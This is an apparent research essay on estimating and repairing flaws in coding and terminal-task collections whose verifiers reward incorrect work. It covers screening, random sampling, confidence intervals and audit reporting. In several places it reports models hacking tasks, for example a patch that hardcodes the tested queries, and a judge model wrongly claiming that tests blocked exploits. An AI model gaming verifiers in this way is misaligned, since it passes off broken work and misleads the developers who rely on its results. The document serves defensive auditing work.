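| 384 rewarded attempts in NVIDIA's data | 2.51 dollars | 0.7 cents | about 65 dollars |
| 873 rewarded attempts in SWE-smith's data | 45.88 dollars | 5 cents | about 530 dollars |
| 485 rewarded attempts in R2E-Gym's data | 26.75 dollars | 6 cents | about 550 dollars |
| 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, attacked in three runs | 14.36 dollars | 29 cents | about 2,900 dollars |

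These sums exclude the cost of the engineers who built the system and the computers that ran the tasks. The first three rows also describe a weaker screen than the last, in which the model actively looked for exploits. The first three cover one existing attempt per task, and an honest attempt at a flawed task does not reveal the flaw.

Inspecting the flagged tasks costs far more than running the screen. If an engineer's hour costs 100 dollars (an invented figure), each inspection costs 55 dollars and inspecting all 555 flagged tasks costs about 30,500 dollars, roughly ten times as much as the most expensive screen in the table. Most of that is spent on the 495 false alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would save 396 inspections, or 218 hours, so it is usually worth running an automatic check of each flag before an engineer sees it.

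### Why the unflagged tasks need a sample too

After auditors repair the 60 confirmed flaws, the collection may still contain flaws that the screen missed. Auditors can't tell how many from the flagged tasks alone. In each of the four collections in the next table, the screen flags 555 tasks, of which 60 are flawed.

| Sensitivity of the screen | Flaws among the 9,445 unflagged tasks | Flaw rate of the whole collection | Flaws expected in 706 unflagged tasks |
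|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 | 0.6 percent | 0 |
| 60 percent | 40 | 1 percent | 3 |
| 20 percent | 240 | 3 percent | 18 |
| 10 percent | 540 | 6 percent | 40 |

Auditors who inspect only flagged tasks get the same result in all four cases. They can easily tell the extreme cases apart by also inspecting a sample of 706 unflagged tasks. If the sample contains three flaws, the whole unflagged group contains about 3 × 9,445/706, or 40, and the estimated sensitivity is 60/100. This estimate is rough, because three flaws in the sample are compatible with anything from about 8 to 117 in the group, which puts the sensitivity between 34 and 88 percent. If the sample contains no flaws, the auditors can be 95 percent confident that the sensitivity is at least about 60 percent. This method measures sensitivity to natural flaws rather than planted ones.

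In practice, a screen can miss many flawed tasks. The attackers used by Zeng and colleagues hacked about half of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 without access to the verifiers' code. Claude Opus 5, which could read the code, hacked every task in another Terminal Bench set. If the two sets are similar, the first screen missed nearly half of the flawed tasks.

Filters between the screen and the final review can also hide flaws. In the NVIDIA audit, Rajan reviewed a case only if the attempt differed from the reference on an input described in the task and two models both called it wrong. Another 164 attempts differed only on other inputs, and there were 8 that only one model objected to. Rajan reviewed none of these, and so calls the flaw rate a lower bound. Inspecting a random 30 of the 164 would have given some idea of how many flaws the filter removed.

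### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems on which the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The audit combined automated and human review. It began with a screen of every task, whereas OpenAI's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that one model often failed. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

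Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks. In one review, AI agents examined each task several times, with access to its code and working environment so they could run the tests and study why models had failed. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decisions, classing 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced software engineers judged each task from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis, and referred disagreements for further investigation. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI's estimate of about 30 percent lies between the two results.

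OpenAI describes no review of the 445 unflagged tasks, so the estimate holds only if few of them are broken. If one in ten were, the estimated share of broken tasks would rise by 6 percentage points. OpenAI could have checked by reviewing 59 unflagged tasks on top of the 286 it reviewed, about a fifth more work. If all 59 had been sound, it could have been 95 percent confident that at most about 5 percent of the unflagged tasks were broken, which would add at most 3 points.

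Most of the reported defects make the tests reject correct work, either because the tests demand details that the task doesn't mention or because the instructions are incomplete or misleading. The category closest to a flaw in the sense used here is tests with low coverage, which let incomplete work pass. The agents' review put 4.1 percent of the benchmark, about 30 tasks, in this category. The engineers chose it as the main problem for 9.4 percent, about 69 tasks, which was the largest difference between the two reviews.

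The filter may also have missed more tasks of this kind, because a weak test produces a pass and leaves no failed attempt to investigate. Rajan later found exploits in a repaired version of the benchmark, which suggests that weak tests can survive careful review. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a decision that hardly depends on whether the true share of broken tasks is 30 or 36 percent. The missing sample would matter much more to a developer who wants to train on the unflagged tasks.

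### Estimating the flaw rate from both phases

Auditors can combine the results of the screen and the close inspection into one estimate:

flaw rate = (share of collection flagged × share of inspected flagged tasks with a flaw) + (share not flagged × share of inspected unflagged tasks with a flaw)

If the auditors inspect all 555 flagged tasks and find three flaws among 706 unflagged tasks, the estimated flaw rate is 0.0555 × 60/555 + 0.9445 × 3/706, or 1.0 percent. The standard error is about 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.26 for 1,261 tasks drawn at random. The two-phase audit therefore estimates the flaw rate slightly more precisely and finds five times as many flaws.

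The formula also works if the auditors draw one sample for close inspection from the whole collection, without regard to the flags. Swensen (1988), in *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements*, credits this version to Tenenbein (1970) and applies it to employment in Norway. Government registers, which covered the whole population but were often out of date, served as the screen, and accurate quarterly interviews with a sample served as the close inspection.

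Suppose auditors draw 1,000 tasks at random and inspect each one closely. The screen flagged 60 of them, and 7 of those have a flaw. Of the other 940, 5 have a flaw. The sample alone gives an estimated flaw rate of 12/1,000, or 1.2 percent. Tenenbein's formula gives 0.0555 × 7/60 + 0.9445 × 5/940, or 1.15 percent. The second estimate is slightly lower because flagged tasks happened to make up 6 percent of the sample but only 5.55 percent of the collection.

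A more recent method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining a machine-learning model's predictions with a small set of accurate measurements. It starts from the share of tasks that the screen flagged and subtracts the screen's average error in the careful sample:

flaw rate = share of collection flagged − (share of careful sample flagged − share of careful sample with a flaw)

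With the same numbers, this gives 5.55 − (6.0 − 1.2), or 0.75 percent. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians had used an algebraically equivalent estimator since the 1970s. The original PPI paper also acknowledges the connection.

Prediction-powered inference is unbiased however poor the screen is. With a large collection, though, it is more precise than the careful sample alone only if the difference between the screen's verdict and the truth varies less than the truth does. When flaws are rare, this roughly means that the screen must make fewer mistakes than there are flawed tasks. In the invented example, the screen makes 535 mistakes (495 false alarms and 40 misses) and there are 100 flawed tasks, so prediction-powered inference is less precise than using the careful sample alone.

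Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) address this problem in *PPI++* by giving the screen a weight. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the screen out. The best weight for a large collection is the covariance between the screen's verdict and the truth, divided by the variance of the verdict. In the sample of 1,000, this weight is about 0.11, and the estimate becomes 1.2 + 0.11 × (5.55 − 6.0), or 1.15 percent, the same as Tenenbein's. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no judgements, no other standard estimator is more precise in large samples than this method with the best weight.

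Adding the screen to the closely checked sample multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 − K, where K is the squared correlation between the screen's verdicts and the truth. The next table assumes a screen with 60 percent sensitivity and a random sample of 1,000 closely checked tasks, which alone gives a standard error of 0.30 percentage points.

| False-alarm rate of the screen | K | Standard error with Tenenbein's formula | Standard error with unweighted prediction-powered inference | Random sample as precise as Tenenbein's formula |
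|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.06 | 0.29 points | 0.68 points | about 1,050 tasks |
| 1 percent | 0.22 | 0.26 points | 0.35 points | about 1,250 tasks |
| 0.1 percent | 0.51 | 0.21 points | 0.21 points | about 1,850 tasks |

With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the screen adds only as much precision as 50 more inspections would. That makes it almost useless for estimating how many tasks are flawed, though it is still very useful for finding them. The screen improves the estimate more when flaws are common. At a flaw rate of 20 percent, the same screen has a K of 0.36.

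The Rogan–Gladen correction is much less precise if the same 1,000 tasks are also used to estimate the screen's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. In the invented example, Chen and colleagues' formula gives it a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, more than four times that of the careful sample alone. This is mainly because the correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate when flaws are rare.

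Weighting the screen does not guarantee an improvement in small samples. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic write that their intervals always improve on those from the careful sample alone, but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only for large samples. The auditors must estimate the weight from the careful sample, and an error in the weight can reduce precision by more than the screen increases it. For normally distributed data, a simple version of the method improves the estimate only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the size of the careful sample. The correlation in the invented example is 0.24, so by that rule a careful sample of 20 tasks would be large enough for the screen to help.

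But flaws are not normally distributed, and most samples of 20 tasks would contain none. Mani and colleagues also give a general formula for a version that estimates the weight on each half of the sample and applies it to the other half. With the rates in the invented example, this version is better than ignoring the screen only if the careful sample has more than about 380 tasks. Estimating the weight and the flaw rate from the same tasks also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. In one of Mani and colleagues' experiments with 20 measurements, such intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time.

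All these methods assume that the careful inspection is correct, which is questionable when a language model does it. In Rajan's audit of SWE-smith's data, two models reviewed the same 169 suspicious attempts, and one judged 60 to be wrong fixes while the other judged 88. Auditors must also finish adjusting the screen before they draw the careful sample. If they tune it until it agrees with the inspection results for those 1,000 tasks, it will appear more accurate than it is on the other 9,000.

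### When to use a screen, a sample or both

The value of a screen for finding flawed tasks depends on how many flags the auditors must inspect for each real flaw. With a sensitivity of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the numbers are:

| Flaw rate | Tasks flagged among 10,000 | Flagged tasks inspected per flaw found | Random tasks inspected per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | about 506 | 84 | 1,000 |
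| 1 percent | 555 | 9 | 100 |
| 10 percent | 1,050 | 1.75 | 10 |

Even a much weaker screen can be useful. With a sensitivity of 10 percent, it would flag 505 tasks in the invented example, 10 of them flawed, so finding each flaw would take about 50 inspections instead of 100. A screen is useless for choosing tasks only when it flags flawed and sound tasks at the same rate.

Screening alone makes sense if the developer wants to remove as many flaws as possible and does not need to know how many remain. It works best when a program can confirm each exploit, because a person then has to review few of the flags. A cheap model can screen well if it has an advantage over the policy. Zeng and colleagues let weaker models read the verifiers, search for exploits and repair what they found. Of 295 tasks that Claude Opus 5 had hacked, 201 then withstood three more attempts by that model. Part of this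 improvement came from moving the verifiers to a separate sandbox rather than from the screen.

A small careful sample alone is better if the developer only wants an estimate, flaws are rare, and the screen raises many false alarms. It is also better if the collection is so small that building a screen would take longer than inspecting most of it, or if reviewers can't keep up with the flags, as happened at Anthropic. A careful sample is also necessary for any kind of flaw the screen can't detect.

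Most developers of large collections will probably want to screen every task by machine and also check a sample closely, even on a limited budget. A team can inspect about 180 tasks in 100 hours. The table compares three ways to use those inspections in the invented example, after a screen has flagged 555 tasks.

| Tasks inspected | Flaws found on average | Power | Highest flaw rate compatible with no flaws in the random part (95 percent confidence) |
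|---|---|---|---|
| 180 from the whole collection | 2 | 84 percent | 1.6 percent of all tasks |
| 180 flagged | 19 | nearly 100 percent | no random part outside the flagged tasks |
| 120 flagged and 60 unflagged | 13 | nearly 100 percent | 4.9 percent of unflagged tasks |

The third plan finds about six fewer flaws than the second, but it would probably reveal if the screen was missing most flaws. If the screen's sensitivity were only 10 percent and the flagged tasks looked the same, 60 unflagged tasks would contain three or four flaws on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 3 percent. A team that has measured the screen's sensitivity on similar tasks can spend more time on the flagged tasks. A team using a new screen should inspect more unflagged tasks and select them before it knows how many flaws the flagged ones contain, so that a good result there does not tempt it to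 skip the unflagged ones.

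## Reading the result and deciding what to do

If auditors inspect 300 randomly chosen tasks and find no flaws, they can be 95 percent confident that the flaw rate is below 1 percent. This limit comes from solving the planning formula for the flaw rate instead of the sample size. A collection of 10,000 tasks could still contain nearly 100 flawed ones. If it contained 98, only about one audit in 20 would miss them all.

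Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to apply the same rule of three whenever they read of a zero complication rate. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a certain complication can be fairly sure its risk is below 2 percent, but the risk could easily be 0.5 percent.

### The range around a count

Suppose the auditors find three flawed tasks among the 300. The natural estimate is a flaw rate of 1 percent, or 100 tasks in the whole collection. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval, the range of flaw rates that fit the result, runs from 0.2 to 2.9 percent, or roughly 20 to 290 tasks. If the true rate were at the lower end, only 2.5 percent of samples would contain three or more flawed tasks. If it were at the upper end, only 2.5 percent would contain three or fewer.

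| Flaws found in 300 tasks | Estimated flaw rate | 95 percent interval | Flawed tasks among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 percent | 0 to 1.2 percent | 0 to 120 |
| 1 | 0.3 percent | 0.01 to 1.8 percent | 1 to 180 |
| 3 | 1 percent | 0.2 to 2.9 percent | 20 to 290 |
| 6 | 2 percent | 0.7 to 4.3 percent | 75 to 430 |
| 10 | 3.3 percent | 1.6 to 6.0 percent | 160 to 600 |

The first row gives 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5 percent risk of error at its upper end. Both figures are correct, but auditors should state which one they use.

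The table assumes that the inspectors recognised every flaw in the tasks they examined. If they found only half, both ends of the interval double, and three flaws in 300 tasks are then compatible with about 40 to 580 flawed tasks.

### What remains after the repairs

In the invented example, a random audit of 300 tasks finds three flawed ones on average. If the flawed tasks are all alike, repairing those three leaves 97 percent of the exposure. If a rewarded exploit occurs in one of every 1,000 episodes on flawed tasks, the expected number of rewarded exploits over the whole run falls from 41 to 40. If the rate is one in 10,000, the probability that the policy finds at least one exploit falls from 98.3 to 98.1 percent. To halve the exposure by random inspection alone, the auditors would have to inspect half the collection, which would take about 2,750 hours.

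If the auditors inspect n of N tasks with sensitivity s, and repair the x flaws they find, the estimate for the rest is:

expected remaining flaws = N × x / (n × s) − x

If auditors find three flawed tasks in a random sample of 300 from a collection of 10,000, an estimated 97 flawed tasks remain undetected if the inspection catches every flaw, and 197 if it catches half. If the sample contains no detected flaws, this estimate is zero, so the auditors should instead report an upper confidence limit on the number of flawed tasks.

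The three findings justify a wider search, but the collection becomes much cleaner only if the developer carries it out.

### What an interval leaves out

A confidence interval covers only the luck of the draw. In three of Rajan's audits, other sources of uncertainty mattered at least as much.

One of them examined 384 rewarded attempts in Open-SWE-Traces, the NVIDIA training data. Rajan's models judged 9 of them, or 2.3 percent, to be wrong fixes, with a 95 percent interval from 1.2 to 4.4 percent. Seven of the nine were partial fixes or broke something else. After one of these patches, for example, a routine meant to pick random items from a stream still returned the first items in their original order. In the other two cases, the tests checked only unrelated work that the original programmers had included in the same change, so a patch that ignored the reported problem could earn full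 reward.

The 2.3 percent is a share of attempts, and the share of flawed tasks may be much higher. *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the data with 207,489 attempts at tasks from about 20,000 code changes, or roughly ten per change. Many attempts at a flawed task are honest solutions. If a fifth of the rewarded attempts at flawed tasks were wrong fixes, a rate of 2.3 percent would imply that about 12 percent of rewarded attempts came from flawed tasks. A developer who wants to know how often training would reward bad work may prefer the share of attempts, but it applies only to the models that made them, and another policy might exploit the same tasks more or less often.

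The interval also does not account for the attempts Rajan left unreviewed. If all eight attempts that only one screening model marked wrong were in fact wrong, the rate would be 4.4 percent. If a tenth of the other 164 were also wrong, the rate would be about 8.7 percent, twice the upper end of the interval.

Unsettled cases matter even more in the audit of SWE-bench Pro V2, the revised version of the benchmark. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of its 642 tasks, once without seeing the tests and once with them. On 23 tasks, a patch passed the official tests but failed an additional test that the reference solution passed. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. The interval for 23 in 100 is 15 to 32 percent, or roughly 100 to 210 of the 642 tasks. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed but Rajan could not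 determine whether it was correct. The share of hackable tasks in the sample could therefore be from 23 to 58 percent, or higher if the attacker missed some.

These flaws remained after the 404-hour repair mentioned earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Most of the repairs addressed tests that rejected correct work or grading software that malfunctioned. Only 34 of the 480 tasks had insufficient tests as their main defect. The engineers did not write new tests, so they discarded 33 of these tasks and repaired the other by adding a single check.

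The way Dan and colleagues searched for defects probably contributed. In one of their last two audits, a language model studied four AI agents' failed attempts, but failed attempts seldom reveal a weak test. In the other, a language model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution. It looked for behaviour that no test covered, but it did not run any code or try to cheat.

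Rajan's audit of Terminal-Bench-Science found no successful attack on any of 61 tasks. The benchmark's verifiers grade scientific results, such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 had up to an hour per task. It was told to work out how the verifier graded, build an imitation verifier and try at least three kinds of attack, without reading the tests or tampering with the grading.

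The audit covered 61 of the benchmark's 70 tasks, so sampling error hardly matters. The same result from a random sample of 61 tasks in a large collection would put the flaw rate below 4.8 percent with 95 percent confidence. But this benchmark gives little information about collections that a program generates by the thousand, because Terminal-Bench, the group that maintains it, selected its tasks from 920 proposals after scientific, technical and final reviews.

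The main uncertainty is how many flaws the agent missed. Rajan also corrupted the reference solutions' outputs for 40 tasks in 780 known ways, for instance by scaling numbers, adding noise or shuffling rows. Five verifiers accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted tables in which other results were missing. The agent had attacked four of these five tasks and failed each time. Four failures out of four are compatible with any sensitivity to such flaws from zero to 53 percent.

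Five in 40 is a rate of 12.5 percent, with an interval from 4 to 27 percent. These flaws may still be less dangerous than those in SWE-bench Pro V2. A policy can easily learn to copy the expected answers into a table, but it may rarely produce a map that is wrong by exactly the factor a loose verifier tolerates. Failed attacks suggest that a task has no easy shortcut. Running the verifier on altered outputs tests whether it checks everything it should.

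### How prior knowledge changes the reading

The 95 percent in a 95 percent confidence interval is how often the method gives an interval that contains the true flaw rate. It is not the probability that the rate for one particular collection lies inside the interval calculated for it. To calculate that probability, auditors must also state what they believed about the rate before the audit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that such prior information is especially valuable when a sample contains no cases.

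A convenient way to express a prior belief about a rate is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. It is roughly equivalent to having already inspected a + b tasks and found a flaws. After an audit finds x flaws in n tasks, the auditors add x to a and n − x to b. The average of the updated distribution is:

expected flaw rate = (a + x) / (a + b + n)

Suppose similar collections have had an average flaw rate of 3 percent, and the auditors give this experience as much weight as 100 inspected tasks. Their beta prior then has a = 3 and b = 97. After a clean sample of 300, a is still 3 and b is 397, so the expected flaw rate is 3/400, or 0.75 percent, which is about 75 flawed tasks in a collection of 10,000.

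The next table compares this prior with two others. The uniform prior treats every flaw rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The prior for a trusted source assumes an average flaw rate of 0.2 percent and has the same weight as 500 inspections.

| Prior | Clean sample of 300: expected rate | 95 percent probability that the rate is below | Three flaws in 300: expected rate | 95 percent range |
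|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.33 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.3 percent | 0.4 to 2.9 percent |
| Similar collections (a = 3, b = 97) | 0.75 percent | 1.6 percent | 1.5 percent | 0.6 to 2.9 percent |
| Trusted source (a = 1, b = 499) | 0.13 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.1 to 1.1 percent |

The prior matters most when the auditors find no flaws. The expected rate then differs by a factor of six between the last two rows, compared with a factor of three when they find three flaws.

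Auditors can't avoid the choice by picking a neutral prior. Winkler and colleagues warn that different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice. For example, after a clean sample of 300, the common prior with a and b both set to 0.5 gives an expected rate of 0.17 percent, half that of the uniform prior.

They also warn that relying on cautious upper limits for the flaw rate may backfire. Suppose a developer must choose between two suppliers. A sample of 60 tasks from the first has no flaws, and a sample of 300 from the second has six. The one-sided upper limits are 4.9 percent for the first supplier and 3.9 percent for the second. Comparing these limits would lead the developer to choose the second supplier, only because the auditors inspected more of its tasks. With a uniform prior, the expected flaw rates are 1.6 percent for the first and 2.3 percent for the second,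 which favours the first.

Published rates are a weak basis for a strong prior because they vary widely between collections. With the same model and much the same method, Rajan found hackable tasks in 23 percent of the sample from SWE-bench Pro V2, 8 percent of DeepSWE, 3 percent of Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1.5 percent of Terminal-Bench-Science. A developer who has only such figures should give them the weight of a few dozen inspections at most. Earlier audits of tasks from the same source by the same inspectors should get more weight.

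### When a clean result is suspicious

If similar collections have flaws in several percent of their tasks, a clean sample may mean that the inspection is weak. When a medical study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

The following calculation shows how much a clean sample can lower confidence in the inspection. Suppose the auditors think there is an 80 percent chance that their inspection works, with a sensitivity of 60 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it barely works, with a sensitivity of 5 percent. They also think there is an 80 percent chance that the flaw rate is 3 percent, as in similar collections, and a 20 percent chance that it is 0.3 percent. They then inspect 300 tasks and find no flaws.

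| Inspection | Flaw rate | Probability before the audit | Chance of a clean sample | Probability after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 3 percent | 64 percent | 0.4 percent | 1 percent |
| Works | 0.3 percent | 16 percent | 58 percent | 39 percent |
| Barely works | 3 percent | 16 percent | 64 percent | 43 percent |
| Barely works | 0.3 percent | 4 percent | 96 percent | 16 percent |

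To get the last column, the auditors multiply the two columns before it and divide each product by the sum of the four products. The probability that the inspection barely works rises from 20 to 59 percent, while the probability that 3 percent of tasks have a flaw falls only from 80 to 44 percent.

Inspecting another 300 tasks in the same way would not help much. Planting 20 flaws would be more useful, because a working inspection should find about 12 of them and a failing inspection only about 1. The auditors can also try a different method on some of the same tasks, as Rajan did with altered outputs.

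### Choosing what to do

The developer can accept the collection, widen the search, repair or drop one stratum, or inspect everything. The choice depends mainly on how the upper end of the interval, corrected for missed flaws, compares with the tolerable flaw rate the developer set before the audit.

If an audit with a sensitivity of 50 percent finds three flaws in 300 tasks, the upper end of the interval for the flaw rate is 5.8 percent. A developer who can accept a rate of 7.3 percent, the figure calculated earlier for a tolerance of 300 rewarded exploits, could repair the three tasks, check related tasks for the same defects and start training. A developer who can accept only 1 percent should not accept the collection, and at that sensitivity even finding no flaws in 300 tasks would be insufficient.

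The location of the flaws can suggest where to act. In the version of the invented example with 2,000 new tasks and 8,000 older ones, new tasks make up about a fifth of a random sample. If all three flaws are in new tasks, chance is an unlikely explanation, because this would happen less than 1 percent of the time if new and older tasks had the same flaw rate.

The next table compares the options after a sample of 300, when 80 of the 100 flawed tasks were new. It assumes that inspectors recognise every flaw, that all repairs work, and that the run has the same number of episodes under each option.

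| Decision | Further inspections | Hours at 33 minutes each | Flawed tasks left on average | Expected rewarded exploits at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after repairing three tasks | 0 | 0 | 97 | 40 |
| Inspect 700 more tasks at random | 700 | 385 | 90 | 37 |
| Inspect and repair all new tasks | about 1,940 | about 1,070 | 19 | 8 |
| Drop all new tasks | 0 | 0 | 19 | 10 |
| Inspect everything | 9,700 | 5,335 | 0 | 0 |

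Inspecting more tasks at random mainly improves the estimate. Finding ten flawed tasks in a sample of 1,000 would narrow the interval to between 0.5 and 1.8 percent. That could settle whether the collection is acceptable, but 90 flawed tasks would remain. To remove flaws, a developer should search where they are likely to be, using a machine screen or an automatic check for the confirmed exploit.

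Dropping the new tasks removes almost as many exploits as repairing them and takes no inspection time. It leaves slightly more exploits because each remaining task receives more episodes. It also discards 1,920 sound tasks, which may teach something that the older ones do not. Dropping makes sense if the developer can easily generate replacements, though these need an audit too. For an isolated flaw, dropping the task is often easier than repairing it, and losing three tasks from a collection of 10,000 makes little difference.

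Inspecting every task by hand is realistic for a few hundred tasks, or for a small stratum in which a single exploit could do real damage. The estimate of 33 minutes per task may be too low where inspectors disagree. Dan and colleagues report that their engineers spent the 404 hours ruling on flags for 200 tasks, about two hours each.

### Repairs that fail

Auditors should count a flaw as repaired only after running the repaired verifier and confirming that the reference solution still passes and the known exploit now fails. Rajan shows that asking a language model instead can be misleading. One model wrote additional tests for eight hackable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and a second model judged that these tests blocked the exploits in seven of them. Running the tests confirmed this for only one task.

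Many of the new tests were wrong. When Rajan ran a further set of tests on the reference solutions, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. One test asserted the opposite of what the function's documentation described. Adding such a test to the verifier would have made it reject correct work.

The judge also approved tests that did not block the exploit. It claimed that a test blocked an exploit in 61 cases that could be checked by running the code, and it was right in only 31. In 16 cases, both the reference solution and the exploit passed the new test.

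A mistake in Rajan's own software also made some of the repair runs read the exploits from a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of their 20 target exploits differed from the confirmed ones. The software reported no error, and Rajan found the mistake only when running the tests on the confirmed exploits.

Eight tasks are too few for a reliable failure rate, and results can be much better when every repair must pass both checks. Rajan later obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data, and for all nine in Open-SWE-Traces. But the earlier result shows how unchecked repairs could lead a developer to underestimate the remaining flaws. Suppose a machine screen finds 60 of the 100 flawed tasks in the invented example, and the developer tries to repair all 60, but only one repair in seven works. About 91 flawed tasks then remain, while the developer believes there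 are 40.

### Auditing again

After a round of repairs, auditors need a fresh random sample from the current list of tasks. Inspecting the original 300 again shows only whether those repairs worked. The list should include repaired tasks and any replacements, because both can have new flaws.

A clean sample is weaker evidence if the developer kept auditing until one appeared. Suppose a developer audits 300 tasks, repairs the flaws found, and repeats this with new samples of 300 until one is clean. If the collection starts with 100 flawed tasks, each early audit has only about a 5 percent chance of being clean, but the chance of at least one clean sample is about 26 percent within five audits and 53 percent within ten. By the tenth audit, about 74 flawed tasks remain. A developer who reports only the last sample would claim a flaw rate of at most 1 percent based on a clean result that was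 almost certain to appear eventually.

The developer can prevent this by fixing the maximum number of audits in advance and dividing the risk among them. With up to five audits and an overall risk of 5 percent, each audit can be allowed a 1 percent chance of missing a collection flawed at the design rate. For a design rate of 1 percent, that requires 459 tasks per audit instead of 299. The developer should also report every audit. If the developer repaired only about a dozen tasks between audits, a clean sample after four flawed ones is weak evidence that the collection is clean. But if the developer repaired a component that thousands of tasks share, the earlier samples describe a different collection, and the clean sample deserves much more weight.

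Editing tasks until they pass a particular check has a similar effect. Dan and colleagues describe an automated audit that flagged 387 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Engineers revised the flagged tasks and reran the audit on each batch until about 700 tasks passed. Two different audits then flagged 200 tasks. The engineers rejected some of these flags, but the project still discarded 89 of the tasks. Because the engineers had revised tasks to pass the first audit, that audit was no longer an independent test of the tasks' quality.

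A second method also helps because it finds different defects. The audit of failed attempts flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the comparison of instructions and tests had missed. It is therefore sensible to re-audit with at least one inspector or method that was not involved in the repairs.

### What an audit report must state

Readers of an audit report should be able to repeat the calculation with different assumptions. The report must identify the exact list of tasks, since developers keep changing their collections, and explain how the auditors drew the sample. It should also state how many tasks gave no result. For example, in the Open-SWE-Traces audit, 16 of the 400 sampled attempts gave no result, more than the nine that were wrong.

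The table shows the entries for an invented audit, planned for a sensitivity of 50 percent.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task list | Version 12 of the collection, 10,000 tasks, duplicates removed, nothing excluded |
| Method of drawing | Simple random sample of 589 tasks, with the random seed recorded |
| Tasks without a result | None |
| Design rate | 1 percent with 95 percent power, fixed before the first inspection |
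| Inspector and attempts | Name and version of the attacking model, three attempts per task with access to the verifier's code, every flag confirmed by an engineer |
| Measured sensitivity | 20 of 40 planted flaws found, or 50 percent (interval 35 to 65 percent) |
| Flaws found | 3 |
| Flaw rate, corrected for missed flaws | 1.0 percent (interval 0.2 to 3.0 percent) |
| Repairs | 3, each checked with the reference solution and the exploit |
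| Expected remaining flaws | About 100 (interval 18 to 293), or up to about 420 if the sensitivity is only 35 percent |
| Earlier audits of this collection | None |

The interval for the remaining flaws is calculated with the sensitivity fixed at 50 percent, so the table also includes a less favourable case. If natural flaws are only half as easy to find as planted ones, the sensitivity is 25 percent and the expected number of remaining flaws rises to about 200.
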